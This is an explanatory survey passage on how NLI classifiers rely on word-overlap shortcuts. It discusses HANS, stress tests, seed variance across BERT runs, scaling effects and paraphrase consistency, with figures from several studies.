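Recent datasets often use a language model instead of crowdworkers. SEA-NLI (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures with 2,160 pairs, each in English and a regional language. In one example, the premise is "Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall" and the hypothesis is "Dan bought a bedding item". The label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. As with "Norvale Electric", the ordinary meaning of the name is misleading.

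GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences, with instructions to avoid high word overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, and native speakers checked them. To look for leftover shortcuts, the team tested a rule that uses only Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Pair A has a similarity of 5/8. The rule predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest.

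The team also filtered the candidate pairs with two classifiers. One was a simple model based on word counts, and the other was DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model. GPT-5.2 rewrote pairs that either classifier labelled correctly, and the team repeated the process for four rounds. The normal set consists of pairs that passed the first round, and the hard set consists of rewritten pairs that passed later. The scores below are weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the label's predictions that are right with the share of its examples that the rule finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores according to how common each label is. Random guessing among three equally common labels gives about 33.3%.

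| English pairs | Overlap rule, weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered set | 56.95% |
| Normal set | 54.09% |
| Hard set | 39.66% |

The first round of filtering barely affected the rule. Entailed hypotheses still had the highest average overlap, at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral hypotheses. The filtering may have had little effect because a simple model of word counts can learn that a particular word goes with a particular label, but can't directly represent that a word occurs in both texts.

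Results on the hard set are more difficult to interpret because its labels are not equally common, which makes 33.3% only a rough guide to chance. A rule based on hypothesis length did better there than on the normal set (54.04% against 39.02%), which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute to the hard set's larger share of entailment pairs. The change in label balance could also explain some of the overlap rule's drop to 39.66%.

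The unfiltered score is the most informative because overlap alone still did far better than chance, even though no crowdworker was trying to save effort and the instructions discouraged reusing words. GPT-5.2 may have learned human writing habits from its training data. It may also be hard to write a sentence that follows from another without repeating some of its words.

### When real evidence becomes an error

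One objection to calling overlap a shortcut is that overlap is real evidence of entailment, so a model that ignored it would discard information. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) disagree in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*. They attribute the signal to peculiarities in how people created the dataset, and say that overlap should give no indication of the label to a model performing actual NLI.

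Both positions are partly right, because they answer different questions. The number of words two texts share is informative to someone who knows nothing else about them, and there is no reason to think that this is true only of crowdsourced data. Asael and colleagues' claim holds for a reader who has understood both texts, because the count then adds nothing. Such a reader can see that "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency" doesn't follow from "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", and the fact that all the words match is no reason to reconsider. Gururangan and colleagues add that artifacts don't make any individual example incorrect. The problem is that the sample overrepresents some kinds of entailment and non-entailment and underrepresents others.

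So a model can reasonably use overlap when it has nothing better to go on. This becomes an error when the sentences contain enough information to determine the answer but the model gives overlap more weight, or when the model applies the likelihood ratio from its training data in a setting where the ratio is different. Suppose that people produce false statements by editing true ones, so that 5% of non-entailed hypotheses have full overlap instead of 0.2%. If everything else is as in SNLI, the likelihood ratio falls from 44 to 1.8. The probability of entailment given full overlap then falls from 96% to 47%, but a model that had learned SNLI's ratio would still estimate it at 96%.

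Pair A shows the first kind of error. Its five shared words are good evidence that both sentences concern the same company and a plant in Ohio, but they don't indicate whether anyone electrified the plant.

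## False entailment in controlled tests

If classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, their errors should reflect this. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read through errors made by a 2017 model that compresses each sentence into its own vector before comparing the two. It was then the most accurate model of this type on MultiNLI. They sampled 100 errors in genres that also appear in the training data and 100 in genres that don't, and sorted them by hand according to apparent cause.

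Word overlap was the largest category, with 29% of the errors in familiar genres and 28% in new ones. In the familiar genres, negation caused 13% and missing world knowledge 12%, while 26% had no obvious cause. In one overlap error, the premise is a question about whether something could "result in a decline in Postal Service volumes", and the hypothesis is that there may not be a decline. The gold label is neutral, but the model predicted entailment.

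Naik and colleagues' 29% covers both false entailment and the opposite mistake, where the model predicts neutral for an entailed hypothesis that shares few words with its premise. Sampling error alone could move the figure by about nine points either way. A reader can see that a misclassified pair shares many words, but testing whether those words caused the error requires changing them and checking the model's new prediction.

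### Adding "and true is true"

In one of their stress tests, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development sets. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. Three annotators labelled a sample of the altered pairs, and their labels matched the originals 91% of the time. In the familiar genres, the 2017 model's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 47.2%, and five other models lost between 10 and 20 points.

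The added phrase lowers the overlap in what the team calls its word overlap test. Pair B's hypothesis would become "Norvale Electric went public in 2019 and true is true", lowering its overlap from 0.67 to 0.40. For five of the six models, wrong predictions of neutral made up at least 74% of the errors, compared with less than 40% before the change. The test therefore provides little evidence about false entailment and more about pairs with few shared words.

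Low overlap probably doesn't fully explain the drop either. In a companion test, the team added the phrase five times to the *premise*. That cannot lower the overlap, but accuracy still fell, to between 48.0% and 63.7%, so the odd phrase or the extra length must cause part of the drop.

### Changing one word

Another stress test does produce false entailments. Naik and colleagues replaced a word in a sentence with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Nearly all the words match, but the intended label is always contradiction. In the familiar genres, the best model labelled 36.4% of these pairs correctly and the worst 6.3%, while guessing gives 33%. On average, false entailments made up 86% of the errors for the four main models. At least two of three annotators confirmed only 86 of 100 sampled labels, so some labels are doubtful, but that can't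 explain scores this low.

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduced a larger and more carefully checked test of this kind. Each hypothesis is a premise from the SNLI training set with one word, or occasionally a short phrase, replaced. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same scene. Every new word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model can't fail simply because the word was missing from that data. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the team dropped any hypothesis that any of them considered incorrect or ungrammatical.

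This left 8,193 pairs. They are easy for people, whose accuracy Glockner and colleagues estimate at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set. They were much harder for models trained on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI test set | One-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |

KIM is a version of ESIM that also receives information from WordNet, a database of relations between words such as synonymy and antonymy. KIM lost 5 points and ESIM lost 22, so most of ESIM's drop comes from lacking information about how the two words are related. A rule that looked up the two words in WordNet and ignored the rest of the sentence scored 85.8%.

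The models without WordNet did well where the new word was a synonym and the label was entailment. ESIM was right on 99.7% of these pairs, but on only 21.0% of the pairs that changed an ordinal number, such as "fifth" to "16th". Glockner and colleagues suspect that the high score on synonyms comes from the words the sentences share rather than from recognising synonymy. ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but only from examples. It was right 40.2% of the time when its training data had no contradiction with the same two words, and 98.5% of the time when there were 100 or more. ESIM therefore seems to predict entailment by default when sentences overlap, and to learn exceptions for individual word pairs.

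Decomposable Attention was less accurate on contradictions when the vectors of the old and new word were more similar. Its accuracy was 46.2% when their cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 20.2% when it was above 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.) This is relevant to pair A because the vectors for "Electric" and "electrified" may be close, and the training data probably contain few contradictions between "opened" and "electrified".

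Contradictions make up 7,164 of the test's 8,193 pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat every system in the study. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the test as a main evaluation of NLI.

### How HANS works

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the challenge set by McCoy and colleagues on which few-shot training produced lopsided results, avoids this problem by balancing the labels. Each of its three parts tests one of their heuristics. The heuristic predicts entailment for every pair in its part and is wrong for half of them.

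| Heuristic | Entailment is correct | Entailment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. / The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. / The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

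A program wrote the sentences by filling in templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It yields pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates for entailed hypotheses and five for non-entailed ones. With 1,000 pairs per template, that makes 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all. McCoy and colleagues kept the parts separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap part is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence part is a complete grammatical unit.

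HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a false hypothesis is neutral or a contradiction. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, but most people would take it to suggest that the actor didn't. McCoy and colleagues score a three-label classifier by taking its most probable label and counting either neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. A model that gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25 therefore counts as predicting entailment, even though the other two add up to 0.60. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities before choosing a label made little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability.

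The team also tested 200 workers on Mechanical Turk and excluded the 105 who missed any of ten very easy control questions. The other 95 averaged 76%. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%.

### What an average hides

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, ESIM, BERT, and SPINN, which builds the meaning of a sentence along its grammatical tree. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on each part of HANS.

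| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Averaged over all six parts, BERT scored 55% and the others 50% or 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But BERT was strongly biased towards entailment. It was right on about 97% of the entailed pairs and 12% of the non-entailed ones, whereas guessing would be right about half the time on each. This bias doesn't show in the average because the labels are balanced, so high accuracy on one offsets low accuracy on the other.

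In the tests with passive sentences, BERT correctly labeled every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" as entailment. It wrongly gave the same label to every pair like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the second sentence reverses who helped whom. Its perfect score on the first type is therefore no evidence that it used the passive to work out who did what.

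BERT did not apply the heuristic to every non-entailed overlap pair. Its 16% score on these pairs is an average over five templates with quite different results. It was right on 39% of the pairs with a conjunction, 25% of those with a prepositional phrase and 18% of those with a relative clause. In a conjunction pair, for example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail that the presidents saw the tourists. BERT scored 0% on passives and on simple swaps of subject and object, which are among the cases that people find simplest.

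### Are the sentences too strange?

Models' low scores on HANS might reflect difficulty with unusual sentences more than a shortcut. Hardly anyone would write "The tourists by the actor called the authors". Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, on which workers from the same marketplace reached 92% in an earlier study. Some of the subsequence pairs are hard for known reasons. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", for example, readers first take "the doctors" to be the object of "presented".

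McCoy and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They chose the core vocabulary so that every noun makes sense with every verb, which rules out sentences like "The book read the student", and they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each relevant construction. The results by label are stronger evidence against the objection. Strange sentences should cause errors on both labels, as they did for the crowdworkers, who scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones. The classifiers were almost perfect on entailed pairs and close to zero on non-entailed ones. The objection also doesn't apply to a swap like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", since both sentences are ordinary English.

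Rajaee and colleagues found with SNLI pairs that human-written sentences lead to the same error. MultiNLI's development set contains similar cases. In one premise, Ca'daan is true to his word to his mare, leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis is "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle". Every word except "kept" occurs in the premise, an overlap of 0.92, but the horses are swapped. One hundred separately trained BERT classifiers all got this pair wrong.

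HANS scores don't measure how often a model errs on ordinary text. Exceptions to the heuristic make up half of HANS but are very rare in MultiNLI, so a model can fail nearly all of them and still do well on sentences people normally write.

### One hundred runs of the same BERT

Those 100 classifiers come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). All started from the same pretrained BERT and trained on MultiNLI for three epochs (passes through the training data). They differed only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

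On MultiNLI, it was hard to tell the runs apart. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On most of HANS they were similar as well. The exception was the non-entailed overlap pairs:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
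| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

One training run never correctly classified pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second, while another run got two out of three right. The standard test couldn't have revealed this difference. Examples where sentences share words without entailment hardly affect the training loss, so how a model classifies them can depend on chance.

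McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many low points that BERT is equally likely to reach in training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later analysis of the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues that supports a version of this idea. In a landscape where position represents a model's weights and height represents its loss, the runs that did relatively well on the overlap pairs lie in one valley, and those that relied on the heuristic lie in another.

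A single run is therefore weak evidence. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, so the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 17. If BERT scores 20% on these pairs after one run of the usual training and 35% after one run with a new method, the method may have had no effect. The original HANS result for BERT, 16%, also came from one run, and it is one standard deviation below the mean of the hundred runs. The exact figure was partly luck, but the general conclusion still holds because even the best run was close to chance.

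### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, summarise the bias in one number, the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong

A model that always follows the heuristic scores 100 − 0 = 100, and one that is always correct scores 100 − 100 = 0. On the overlap part of HANS, the 2019 BERT classifier scored 95 − 16 = 79.

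Bandel and colleagues trained base (about 110 million parameters) and large (about 355 million) versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. Because results vary between runs, they trained each model six times and reported the median. They tested the models on the overlap part of HANS after one and six epochs of training.

| Model | Epochs | MultiNLI | Entailed | Non-entailed | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
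| BERT base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

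Model size and training time both strongly affect accuracy on the non-entailed pairs. After one epoch, the large RoBERTa scored 81.4% on these pairs and the base model 9.7%, though the large model was only two points more accurate on MultiNLI. After six epochs, the large RoBERTa averaged 96% on this part of HANS, which Bandel and colleagues call practically solved. The earlier result for BERT fits this pattern. The hundred runs of three epochs averaged 28%, between the 3.6% after one epoch and the 43.5% after six.

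The HEUR score measures bias rather than skill, so it can also make a model look better than it is. BERT base improved from 93.7 to 18.5, but only 39.9 of those 75.2 points came from higher accuracy on non-entailed pairs. The other 35.3 came from a drop in accuracy on entailed pairs, from 97.3% to 62.0%. After six epochs, BERT base had a slightly better HEUR score than RoBERTa base, but its average accuracy was 53%, compared with 87% for RoBERTa. Random guessing would score about 0, so the HEUR score needs to be reported with both accuracies.

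The benefit of longer training seems to conflict with the few-shot experiments of Utama and colleagues, in which extra passes through the data didn't restore accuracy on non-entailed pairs. The difference may arise because a few-shot sample contains almost no exceptions to learn from. With the full training set, a model that already handles the common cases may start to learn from the exceptions.

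Bandel and colleagues think that large models do better because of pretraining, which may help them learn from rare examples. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words better. The large models' perplexity was 4% to 8% lower than the base models' on the most probable fifth of the sentences, and 15% to 33% lower on the least probable fifth. This is suggestive, but it comes from two model families, and an unusual Wikipedia sentence is not the same as an exception to the overlap heuristic.

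The effect of size was also less regular outside NLI. Bandel and colleagues trained models to decide whether two questions are paraphrases and tested them on questions with high overlap, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". After six epochs, the large RoBERTa had a HEUR score of 70.9, slightly worse than the base model's 68.2 (higher is worse). A change that eliminates the heuristic on HANS evidently doesn't always eliminate it on other tasks.

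### HANS results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments suggest that larger models can avoid the shortcut more easily but may still use it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) made a classifier by adding an output layer for the three labels to Llama-2-7B, which is about 20 times as large as the large RoBERTa. They trained it on different amounts of MultiNLI and then on new pairs written by a second Llama-2-7B. They expected the generated pairs to strengthen the shortcut, raising accuracy on MultiNLI and lowering it on HANS. This happened clearly only in the model first trained on 20,000 MultiNLI examples.

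The generated data may have been too similar to MultiNLI to do much harm. Entailments made up 92% of the generated pairs with full overlap, compared with 90% in the original training data. When Zhang and Pavlick selected pairs so that a hypothesis had full overlap exactly when it was entailed, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs dropped towards zero. A model with seven billion parameters will therefore learn the shortcut if nothing in its further training contradicts it.

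Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa by searching automatically for shortcuts not specified in advance. One language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests kept those associated with a particular label in MultiNLI. Another language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, it had been using the pattern. By this test, BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The search rediscovered the known biases from lexical overlap and negation. RoBERTa did not rely on some patterns associated with contradiction that misled BERT.

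These studies use base models from 2018, 2019 and 2023. Researchers do not appear to have published HANS scores for classifiers fine-tuned from models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much of the bias such classifiers would still have.

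## Why models miss that an IPO means a company went public

HANS tests whether a model accepts a hypothesis too easily. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, so HANS can't test whether a model misses an entailment like pair B. In pair B, "Norvale Electric held its IPO in 2019" entails "Norvale Electric went public in 2019", and a model has to accept the hypothesis even though "went" and "public" don't appear in the premise.

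### From "IPO" to "went public"

To infer the hypothesis from the premise, a reader has to expand an abbreviation, know what kind of event it names, understand an idiom, and check that the company and the year match. A model can fail at any of these steps.

A model may not connect "IPO" with "initial public offering", especially if its tokenizer splits the abbreviation or discards capitals. Writing out the phrase would also put "public" in both sentences, raising the overlap from 4/6 (0.67) to 5/6 (0.83). A model that relies on shared words might therefore get the expanded pair right without having learned anything about shares.

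A rough definition of "IPO" may not be enough to tell whether a company went public, because the verb matters too. Korry (2004) reported in *Google Files to Offer Public Stock*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that Google had filed for an IPO but that the first day of trading was probably months away. A model that links "IPO" with "went public" without accounting for the verb will wrongly infer from "Norvale Electric filed for an IPO in 2019" that the company went public that year.

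"Went public" can mean that a company began selling shares to the public or that someone disclosed something, as when an engineer goes public with a complaint. Here the subject is a company and no "with" follows, which points to the stock-market sense, but a model has to have learned this. What other verbs entail also depends on context. *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) contrasts "Bezos runs Amazon", where running entails leading, with "My mac runs macOS", where it means executing.

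The shared words help a model match the company and the year, but a model that relies on them alone can miss how they relate to the event. For example, "Norvale Electric bought shares in an IPO in 2019" contains the right company, event and year, but a different company went public.

A network may have learned to associate "IPO" directly with "went public" from articles that use both, without working through these points one at a time. That association would be enough to label pair B correctly, but it would also produce the errors about filing for an IPO and buying shares in one.

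Pair B can fairly require outside knowledge. The 2005 PASCAL challenge assumed that readers share common background knowledge. In one of its examples, a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, written in 2010, Clark (2018) analysed about 20 pairs from a later round to work out what a system would have to know. Methods built around such knowledge had achieved little success in the challenges by then.

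### The inference runs only one way

A company that has completed an IPO has gone public, but a company can go public without holding IPO. The SEC's *Types of Registered Offerings*, a guide from the US securities regulator, describes three routes:

| Route | What happens | Does the company hold an IPO? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | The company sells newly issued shares to investment banks, which sell them on, mainly to institutional investors. | Yes |
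| Direct listing | Existing shareholders sell shares directly to the public, typically without the company raising new money. | No |
| Merger with a listed shell company (SPAC) | The shell company holds an IPO and then merges with a private company, generally within two years. | No, the shell company does |

The guide gives the views of SEC staff and has no legal force, but it is good evidence of how people in the field use the words. The merger route is the hardest for a model. Suppose Norvale Electric went public in 2019 by merging with a shell company that had held its IPO in 2018. Articles about Norvale Electric would probably mention an IPO, but it would be the shell company's IPO in 2018.

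Pair B's label is therefore entailment, but swapping the premise and hypothesis changes the label to neutral. A model that treats "held its IPO" and "went public" as synonyms will get pair B right and the reversed pair wrong. A rule that relies only on the similarity between two phrases must also give both directions the same label, because similarity doesn't depend on the order of the phrases.

Some annotators would still accept the reversed pair as entailment if the hypothesis only had to be very likely. In the 2005 PASCAL challenge, one premise mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The pair is labelled entailment, although he could have died of his wounds the following year. By this standard, the reversed pair's label depends on how often companies go public by the other routes. The SEC describes those routes as popular in recent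 years, which favours a neutral label.

Negating both verbs is another way to check the direction of an entailment. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (2024), a study of verb entailment in large language models, uses prompts of this kind. Succeeding entails trying, so *not* trying entails *not* succeeding. Likewise, if Norvale Electric didn't go public in 2019, it didn't hold its IPO that year. But if it held no IPO, it may still have gone public through a direct listing or a merger.

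### Accuracy as overlap falls

A lack of shared words might push a model towards non-entailment regardless of what it has learned about IPOs, a tendency called the reverse overlap bias. To look for it, Rajaee and colleagues combined SNLI's training, development and test sets into one evaluation set and sorted the pairs into seven groups by overlap. Their models were trained on MultiNLI, so none of these pairs came from the models' training data. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

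| Word overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
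| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

As overlap falls, both models miss more entailments and wrongly predict fewer. The bias towards entailment appears almost only at full overlap, while the opposite pattern appears in several groups.

Rajaee and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in SNLI and MultiNLI between low overlap and non-entailment. For example, if low-overlap hypotheses were half as common among entailed pairs as among non-entailed ones, low overlap would reduce the probability of entailment from 33% to 20%. A model that relied on this correlation would classify most low-overlap pairs correctly but miss the entailed ones. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023) tentatively offers a similar explanation for entailed pairs that a model labelled neutral: neutral hypotheses tend to contain more words missing from the premise.

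It is less clear when the reverse bias, which appears at low overlap, arises. Rajaee and colleagues' few-shot experiments suggest that fine-tuning causes the overlap bias, but they measured it on HANS, where overlap is always full, so they don't show whether fine-tuning also causes the reverse bias.

Even an unbiased model that judged only meaning could produce the pattern in the table, because low overlap makes entailed pairs harder and non-entailed pairs easier. In one entailed pair, young people playing poker at a table become "youthful human beings" gathered around "a flat surface" for a card game, so a model has to match several phrases to recognize the entailment. In a non-entailed pair with similar overlap, a woman sitting in a flowering tree becomes a woman beating eggs for her husband's breakfast, which is obviously a different scene.

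The last two rows of the table also fit poorly with a simple overlap rule. Both models were more accurate on entailment pairs with no shared words than on those with a little overlap, by 6 points for BERT and 9 for RoBERTa. If fewer shared words always made a model less likely to predict entailment, it would miss the most entailments when no words match. Some hypotheses with no shared words may be easy because they are short and general, such as "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI contains mislabelled examples, especially in its less common groups.

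### Debiasing aimed at high overlap

Rajaee and colleagues tested whether three existing debiasing methods reduced the reverse bias:

- Longer training, with 20 passes through MultiNLI instead of three.
- Extra training on about 66,000 examples that a simple model had never learned, or had learned once and then forgotten.
- Training the main model alongside a small model that picks up superficial patterns, so that the main model learns less from examples those patterns already solve.

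All three methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs, from 29.3% to 32.6% with longer training, 55.9% with the extra examples and 62.2% with the small model. But the last method also lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 98.5% to 71.6%.

At low overlap, none of the methods did much better than ordinary training. This is not very surprising, because making a model less likely to predict entailment can correct false entailments, but a model that misses pair B needs to predict entailment more often when words differ.

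The team also removed 1,801 entailed pairs with an overlap of at most 0.2 from the extra training examples. Accuracy on HANS barely changed, from 73.8% to 73.7%. They concluded that such pairs aren't the main reason the method works. But they don't report the effect on low-overlap pairs, where these examples would be most likely to matter.

### The same meaning in other words

Comparing groups of different pairs mixes the effect of wording with that of difficulty. Rewording a single pair comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) reworded pairs from the first three PASCAL challenges in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*. A language model rewrote the premises and hypotheses, and the team discarded rewrites that were too similar to the originals. Crowdworkers then checked the grammar and meaning of the rest. The team also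 removed 52 examples in which a small shift in meaning could have changed the label.

The resulting test, P̂aRTE, has 1,126 examples, each with an original pair and a reworded one. The rewording changes only the premise in 402 examples, only the hypothesis in 602, and both in 122. A model counts as consistent if it gives the same label before and after the rewording, even if that label is wrong.

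RoBERTa and BERT, both trained on MultiNLI, changed their predictions on 8.0% and 9.5% of the examples. GPT-3, which received no training on the task, changed 10.1%. Two simpler models changed about 15% and 17%. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of these changes because corrections and new errors nearly cancel out. BERT's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.6%.

The models were less consistent when both sentences were new, and the three stronger ones changed 12% to 14% of their predictions. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its initially correct predictions and 20.9% of its initially incorrect ones, so rewording may matter most for pairs that are already difficult for a model.

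Verma and colleagues found no meaningful difference between entailed and non-entailed pairs in how often rewording changed a model's prediction. If rewording usually lowered the overlap and models took low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, predictions should change more often on entailed pairs. The result is only weak evidence against this reverse bias, because the team limited how closely each new sentence resembled its original, not how many words the premise and hypothesis shared. Rewording could therefore raise the overlap as well as lower it.

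### When a model accepts a paraphrase and then rejects it

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, took pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly and used a language model to reword each hypothesis. They added the condition that the same classifier must predict that the original hypothesis and the rewording entail each other, which makes a later change of label harder to attribute to a difference in meaning. Once they had five such rewordings, they paired each with the original premise and checked whether the classifier's label changed.

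In one example, the premise is "There were beads of perspiration on his brow". Both the original hypothesis, "Sweat built up upon his face", and the reworded one, "The sweat had built up on his face", follow from it. If a classifier accepts the first hypothesis and treats the two as equivalent, it should also accept the second. To check the method, two annotators compared 100 original hypotheses with their rewordings and judged 99% of the pairs equivalent.

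In this test, a classifier is consistent on a pair only if it keeps the correct label for all five rewordings. The table shows how often at least one rewording changed the label, averaged over six classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including versions of RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa.

| Source of the pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 13.4% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 12.9% |
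| SNLI | 18.7% | 19.4% | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Size made little difference. On MultiNLI, the rate was 13.8% for the smallest DeBERTa and 11.5% for the largest.

These figures overstate how often a single rewording changes a prediction. On MultiNLI, the rate per rewording could be anywhere from about 2.6%, if only one of the five rewordings changed the prediction for each affected pair, to 12.9%, if all five did. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that about half of the changes are to the opposite label, but they include every change from neutral, which has no opposite. A rewording produced a prediction of contradiction for only 2.8% of MultiNLI's entailed pairs. In roughly four out of five cases where a prediction of entailment changed, it changed only to neutral.

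That last result fits a model that misses entailments when words differ. But neutral pairs changed slightly more often than entailed ones, and contradictions changed too, so a bias towards non-entailment can't explain everything.

The inconsistency suggests that the classifiers have learned something they fail to use. A classifier that treats the two hypotheses about sweat as equivalent might reject one of them because it doesn't apply what it learned to the premise. But it might also have accepted the two as equivalent because they share so many words. Five of the six words in "Sweat built up upon his face" also occur in the reworded version, while only "his" occurs in the premise. To infer either hypothesis from the premise, a model needs the facts that perspiration is sweat and that the brow is part of the face, but it needs neither to compare the hypotheses with each other.

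### Changing words without changing overlap

*MERGE* (2025) is a useful control because it changes the words but keeps the overlap the same. It replaces a noun, verb or adjective that both sentences share with the same new word in each, which changes what the sentences are about but should preserve the reasoning and the label. In pair B, a similar change to the company's name would give "Norvale Foods held its IPO in 2019" and "Norvale Foods went public in 2019".

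Language models that fill in missing words suggested the replacements. The team kept a new word only if it belonged to the same word class as the old one and was at least as probable in both sentences. The team also dropped original pairs with fewer than 20 variants, which left 2,222 from SNLI and 7,679 from MultiNLI. In manual checks, 91% to 100% of the final variants were good, depending on the dataset.

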